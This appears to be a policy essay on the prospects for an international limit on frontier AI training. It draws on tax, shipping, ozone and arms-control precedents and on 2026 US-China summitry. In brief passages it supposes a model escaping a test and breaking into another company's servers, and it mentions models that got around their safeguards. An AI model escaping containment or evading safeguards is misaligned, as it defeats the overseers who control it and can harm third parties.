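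Bloomberg Government's *Countries Carve Out US Business From Global Minimum Tax* notes that American companies must still pay the top-up taxes that countries charge on profits made within their own borders. Singapore can therefore still collect 15% from an American company there. But if Singapore abolished its top-up tax, no other country could use the two rules to collect the difference from that company, so the exemption also weakens the pressure on small states. In *The OECD's "Side-by-Side" System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax*, Milin and Georges still prefer this outcome to the tax's complete collapse.

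The part of the design that worked best on small states has no close equivalent in AI. Foreign governments can take back the profit from a low tax rate without the low-tax country's help, but not the military or scientific advantage of a frontier model. An exemption like the American one is easier to imagine in an AI agreement. The most powerful member could ask the others to accept its domestic rules as equivalent to the common limit, and threaten to impose tariffs or cut off their chips if they refused.

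### Ship registries and the market for lax rules

Small states can also make money by offering weaker rules than others. A merchant ship is mainly subject to the laws of the country whose flag it flies, and many countries will register a foreign owner's ship for a fee. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register more than 40% of the world's shipping capacity. In 1986 governments negotiated a UN convention that would have required closer ties between ships and their flag states, but it never took effect because too few of them ratified it.

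European governments had more success using their ports. Since 1982 they have coordinated inspections of foreign ships, and they can detain a dangerous ship under any flag. Ships under a flag with a bad record face more inspections, so a registry that tolerates poor safety may lose customers. Liberia and the Marshall Islands now do well in rankings of flags by inspection record.

Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, however, hundreds of old tankers have carried Russian oil in defiance of Western restrictions. Many have re-registered in countries such as Gabon, Cameroon and the Comoros, and some fly false flags. They can avoid European ports by sailing to countries that want the oil, including China and India. Losing access to Western markets matters little to the tankers' owners while such large buyers remain.

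Belfield's "compute haven" would be the AI version of a lax registry. It would be harder to set up, because it needs tens of thousands of chips, while a registry needs little more than an office. But if a major power supplied the chips, several small states might compete for the business.

### What made states give way

In the ozone, banking and tax cases, small states mostly complied when they would otherwise have lost markets, access to foreign banks or tax revenue. The most lasting exceptions went to powerful states or to countries that a powerful state chose to protect. This suggests that small states alone are unlikely to defeat a limit on AI, but the pattern has important counterexamples. India and China joined the ozone treaty for money, Russia once reformed to get off a FATF list, and American protection helped to stop two nuclear programmes. North Korea built nuclear weapons despite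 being poor and under heavy sanctions.

Whether a state complies may depend more on how badly it wants what is banned than on its size. Monaco could tighten its banking rules and remain rich, and Korea could make electronics without CFCs. Pakistan and North Korea believed they needed nuclear weapons to survive, so ordinary penalties had little effect. A Gulf state would probably behave more like Monaco if it wanted frontier AI mainly to diversify its economy, and more like Pakistan if it came to see frontier AI as its best protection against Iran.

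These cases also provide little evidence about a limit that would bind the great powers. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) argues that non-proliferation is an incomplete model for halting AI, because it keeps a technology from spreading but lets those who already have it continue. Under a halt, the United States and China would have to stop too.

MIRI prefers the comparison with military alliances between rivals, such as the Western powers and the Soviet Union against Nazi Germany, or the Chinese Nationalists and Communists against Japan. In both cases, enemies made great sacrifices to cooperate because they faced a worse danger. But an AI halt might have to last for decades, and the longest of the seven alliances on MIRI's list lasted ten years. Their members also faced an enemy they could see, while governments still disagree about how dangerous advanced AI is. Even during the war against Hitler,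 the Soviet Union was spying on the American and British atomic bomb project, and it tested its own bomb four years after the war ended.

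## Do the major powers want limits, and would they hold others to them?

A limit on frontier AI depends more on the United States and China than on any other country, because they own most of the chips and train nearly all the leading models. Their presidents met three times in 2026 and discussed AI each time. They agreed to keep talking and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, but neither government has publicly proposed a limit on training.

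### What the summits produced

When President Trump visited Beijing in May, he and President Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, said afterwards that the two "leading AI powers" needed to work together to govern the technology, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

Xi's visit to Washington in September went a little further. The two governments established a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November, and agreed to create the incident channel. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists these steps as its seventh item.

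The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI of every kind, not just AI far beyond human ability, and on 29 September he ordered federal agencies to do the same. The White House said China had agreed to adopt the term (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese list mentions no such agreement and uses "AI" throughout. Otherwise the two governments' descriptions of the dialogue, both quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical.

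Some people compare the incident channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. It could help if, for example, an American model escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese company's servers. A quick call might stop Beijing from mistaking the accident for an attack. But Berkowitz notes that nobody has explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. The channel also gives neither side the right to inspect anything. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

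The outcome of the third meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, is less clear. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, but doesn't explain what these are. Xinhua's account, in Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), doesn't include the phrase. It says that Xi asked for closer coordination against AI's security risks, and that Trump named super intelligence, along with farm products and energy, as an area for more cooperation.

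The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said more specifically that the presidents had agreed neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. He may have been describing the guardrails, but Xinhua's account leaves this out too. In 2024, Xi and President Biden had made a narrower promise that humans would control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Such promises concern how armies use AI, so both countries could keep them and still train models of any size.

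### From a race to self-policing

American policy has become more cautious in 2026, though it still favours speed. In July 2025 the White House described AI as a race for global dominance and promised to remove rules that slowed companies down. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes two directives from June 2026 that partly change this approach. One lets the National Security Agency decide which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models", and sets up a voluntary government review before release. The other requires testing of AI systems for national security, but also directs agencies to adopt AI faster.

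Klare attributes the change to models that got around their safeguards, a dispute with Anthropic over military uses, and the ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos to find flaws in software. These concerns are about particular models and who controls them, and they have led the administration to want better testing, which doesn't require slowing anyone's training.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies signed on 29 September, follows the same approach. The signatories were Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have:

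- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment, including the risk that it helps with cyber, biological or chemical attacks or hacks other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. The accord creates no legal duties, though its text allows for laws later. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Amodei called the accord "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility.

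The accord might still help with a future limit. Outside auditors would gain experience inside frontier companies, and inspectors could later use their methods. But a company could pass every audit while training a model ten times larger than its last. Microsoft and Amazon, which own much of the hardware, didn't sign, and neither did any Chinese company. In the newspaper column *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, Mahmood (2026) suspects that the accord may be a convenient cover for companies that want to cut unprofitable spending.

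In Shenzhen, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that super intelligence was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that needed careful management. He then said the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation" and anything that would control and stifle the technology, according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). In Anadolu Ajansı's Turkish report, *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026), he opposed "globalist" regulation instead. If that wording is accurate, he may object more to international bodies than to strong rules as such. Either way, he would presumably reject a treaty that capped training.

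### What China says it wants

China's public position sounds more favourable to limits. At the Washington summit, Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control" (ABC News, *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026), and he repeated the idea in Shenzhen. In June, People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, had called for cooperation in *Making AI new frontier for China-U.S. cooperation* (2026). Academics at Fudan University (2026) consider the long-term prospects promising.

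However, China wants AI to spread quickly through its economy. Xi told the same Asia-Pacific meeting that AI and the digital economy were "the engines of innovation-driven growth". Calling for human control commits China to very little, since nearly every developer claims to want that. A ceiling on training would restrict China less than the United States at the moment, because China has far fewer chips. Chinese support for one would therefore be weak evidence that China is willing to make sacrifices.

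The Chinese government has its own reasons to fear uncontrolled AI. Mahmood writes that the country's spy chief has described AI as a serious threat to the Communist Party's rule. A government that censors the internet might well prefer that nobody build a system it can't control.

China is less likely to support the usual methods of enforcement. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, it opposed forming exclusive groups to hold back other countries' AI, and using technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" to disrupt supply chains. It was referring to American chip controls, but refusing to sell chips to a country that rejected the limits would look much the same. China might accept such a refusal if the UN Security Council ordered it or if China helped make the decision, as it did with the UN sanctions on North Korea.

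Beijing would also have to make its own companies comply. Local officials gain from companies that bring growth and prestige, so some might help a favoured developer hide a large training run. During the anti-pollution campaign of the 2010s, some local governments under-reported emissions and disabled monitors until Beijing sent its own inspectors. China does already admit international inspectors to some civilian nuclear sites, though a limit on AI would require similar access to many more sites, most of them owned by private companies.

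### Britain and the United Nations

Britain is trying to bring the two powers into a wider agreement. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out his plan to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

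As described so far, the Compact has no ceiling on training and no penalty for staying out. The G20 includes the United States, China and Saudi Arabia, but not the Emirates, Qatar, Singapore, Israel or Switzerland. It works by consensus, so Burnham would need Trump's agreement. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, according to *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026). So for now, Britain wants other countries to accept independent checks that its own law doesn't require.

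The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, briefed the UN Security Council on AI's risks on 23 September. The Council can order every country to impose sanctions, but the United States and China can each veto such an order. The General Assembly can't order sanctions, but in 2025 it created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual meeting, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. When it appointed the experts in February 2026, only the United States and Paraguay voted against.

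The UN's work on autonomous weapons shows how slow this route can be. After 13 years of discussion, governments agreed on 21 November to start developing international rules (The Science Diplomat, 2026, *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*). Experts have two years to write them, and governments haven't decided whether they will be binding. The United States had proposed taking five years to reach a nonbinding agreement. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, frontier runs will use about 3,000 times as much compute after five years.

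### Should Washington build a bigger lead first?

Some American policymakers want an AI agreement with China, but only once the United States has a larger lead. As Mahmood describes their plan, the United States would first close the gaps in its export controls and extend its lead from the present 6–12 months to as much as two years. By then, China would expect to fall further behind with every month it waited, so it should prefer a quick deal to a worse one later.

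A larger lead would also give the United States more time for precautions, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model, and would keep it ahead if the talks failed.

The difficulty is how long this would take. If Chinese developers progress at a fraction *r* of the American speed, then after *t* months

lead = present lead + (1 − r) × t

The table gives the time needed to reach a lead of 24 months.

| Chinese speed compared with American | Starting from a 12-month lead | Starting from a 6-month lead |
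|---|---|---|
| Stopped completely | 12 months | 18 months |
| Half | 2 years | 3 years |
| Three-quarters | 4 years | 6 years |

Even if every Chinese developer stopped work, the American lead would grow by at most one month each month. If tighter controls halved China's speed, the United States would need two or three years to build the lead it wanted before talks. By then, the largest training runs would be 25 to 125 times larger if the recent trend continued, and any limit set near today's frontier would be long out of date. This estimate assumes a steady American pace. Automated research could produce the same lead sooner, but it would also bring dangerous systems sooner.

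China would also act while the United States delayed talks. If it learned that the United States would negotiate only from a position of dominance, it would have more reason to steal models, make its own chips and smuggle in those it can't make. Bessent says China has ordered few H200 chips because it is trying to build its own chip industry, though he thinks it is many years behind. A longer delay would give that industry more time to grow.

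American leaders might also lose interest in a deal as their lead grew. A country six months ahead can gain some security from a limit that binds its rival. If it were two years ahead, it would give up much more by stopping, and its companies and generals would say so. If Salib is right that China won't accept permanent second place, then the larger the lead Washington wanted the treaty to preserve, the less likely China would be to sign.

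Starting talks now has risks too. China could use them to delay new chip controls while it caught up, and neither side can yet verify a limit on what data centres compute. But the two governments could discuss inspections, incident reports and common definitions while the export controls stayed in force. Harack and colleagues thought the missing verification methods would take about five years of serious work to develop, which is a reason to begin before anyone settles a treaty's terms.

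### Did past arms treaties need equals?

Mahmood also makes a historical argument for waiting. He writes that every bilateral agreement on strategic arms came either when the two sides were roughly equal or after one had decided it couldn't win and should accept a disadvantage. SALT II, for example, set equal limits for the United States and the Soviet Union, and New START did the same for the United States and Russia. He knows of no case in which unequal states agreed to regulate a critical technology and the leader gave up its overall advantage.

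The United States has sometimes accepted arms limits when it was ahead or could have pulled ahead. In 1963 it had about 28,000 nuclear warheads and the Soviet Union about 4,000, yet the two agreed with Britain to stop testing in the atmosphere, in space and underwater. The first SALT agreement, in 1972, let the Soviet Union keep more missile launchers than the United States, partly because the United States was ahead in putting several warheads on one missile. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States accepted equality with Britain and scrapped unfinished battleships, although it could have built a larger fleet than any other country.

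These cases show that unequal powers can agree on limits, but they only partly answer Mahmood. The test ban allowed underground tests, so the United States didn't have to give up its lead. The naval treaty allowed Japan only three-fifths of the American tonnage in large warships. Japan signed, came to resent the ratio, and gave notice in 1934 that it would leave. Countries might be able to negotiate an AI treaty that locked in an American advantage, but it could still collapse within a decade or so.

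A common ceiling on training compute would stop the United States first and let China catch up to the same level, even though it would look equal on paper, as the SALT II limits did. An American president would accept this only if he feared more powerful AI, whoever built it, more than losing the lead, and Trump has given no sign that he does.

### Selling chips to the states it would police

If the two powers agreed, denying chips to holdouts would fall mostly to the United States, which profits from chip sales. When Trump approved H200 sales to China in December 2025, he said the US government would receive 25% of the revenue. Washington has also licensed large sales to the Gulf and welcomed Gulf investment in return.

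Nvidia has only modest sales at stake in the Gulf. The first phase of Stargate UAE has about 1% of the computing power that Nvidia is likely to ship in 2026, and even the finished site would have less than 10%. Nvidia could probably sell those chips elsewhere while demand exceeded supply. Abu Dhabi's investments and military cooperation would be harder to replace, so the risk of losing them, more than the loss of chip sales, might make an American president hesitate to punish it.

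The sales also give Washington leverage, because it can withhold later deliveries. The conflict of interest would be most damaging in doubtful cases, such as when the operator of a Gulf data centre had turned away inspectors but hadn't clearly broken a rule. American officials would have commercial and diplomatic reasons to accept a weak explanation.

The November chip rule shows that Washington will sometimes restrict its own companies' sales to third countries, but the rule was meant to keep Chinese companies from renting American chips abroad. Trump gave his speech against regulation only days later, as Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) reports. So far, the United States has policed other countries to protect its lead over China, and it is unclear whether it would also police them to enforce a limit that bound American companies.

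China would also have a conflict of interest. Its developers publish the best open-weight models, which give China influence in countries that can't afford American systems. Beijing would have to stop its companies from publishing models above the agreed ceiling to keep holdouts from getting them.

### What small states have signed

Small states have mostly been willing to sign international statements on AI. The table covers the six that could matter most to a limit, because of their money and chips or their skills.

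| Document | Signed by | Did not sign |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, Israel, Switzerland | Qatar |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, Israel, Switzerland | Qatar |
| Council of Europe convention on AI, from 2024 | Israel, Switzerland | Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Singapore |
| San Francisco Declaration, 2026 | Emirates, Qatar, Singapore, Israel | Saudi Arabia, Switzerland |

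In the Bletchley Declaration, 28 countries and the European Union recognised that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. The United States and China both signed it. The Seoul statement came closer to a limit, because its signatories planned to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards. China didn't sign it, and no common thresholds followed. The Council of Europe convention, which protects human rights and democracy, binds the countries that ratify it, but it exempts national security and doesn't restrict training.

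Some of these governments have also tried to shape the rules. Singapore brought American, Chinese and other researchers together in 2025 to agree on priorities for safety research. Switzerland plans to host a summit in Geneva in 2027, the next in the series that began at Bletchley. In 2024, the Emirates' cabinet adopted a foreign policy on AI whose principles include cooperation and safety. In their 2025 partnership with Washington, the Emirates also promised to bring their security rules closer to American ones and to prevent the diversion of American technology.

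None of the six has promised to accept a limit, and none is known to have said that it would defy one. Signing the documents didn't require them to give up anything they were planning to do, but it does suggest that they want to be on good terms with the countries that make the rules. A small state would find it much easier to refuse a limit if the United States had refused too.

### The reasons leaders give

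Leaders who reject limits mostly talk about China. In September, Trump played down the need to slow AI development, telling reporters that "whoever wins with AI wins." Bessent argues that keeping the American technological lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models that hackers are using. Amodei, who wants to slow frontier AI development, warned the same month that Chinese companies could eventually pull ahead. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that the American and Chinese governments both want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes "aggressive action together" very difficult.

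None of them mentions the Emirates, Singapore or any other small state as a reason not to stop. Trump's other main argument, that regulation would stifle a valuable technology, would apply even if the United States had no competitors. Public statements don't reveal everything that worries governments, and small states might attract more attention once the largest developers had stopped. But the rivalry between the United States and China is what keeps leaders from negotiating a limit today.

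That rivalry doesn't stop them from agreeing on what a third country may build. At the September summit, they agreed that Iran should honour its commitment not to develop nuclear weapons. But the two governments published no plan for making Iran comply, and China has bought Iranian oil for years despite American sanctions. If they took the same approach to AI, a country that rejected limits might face disapproval from both powers and still be able to trade with one of them.
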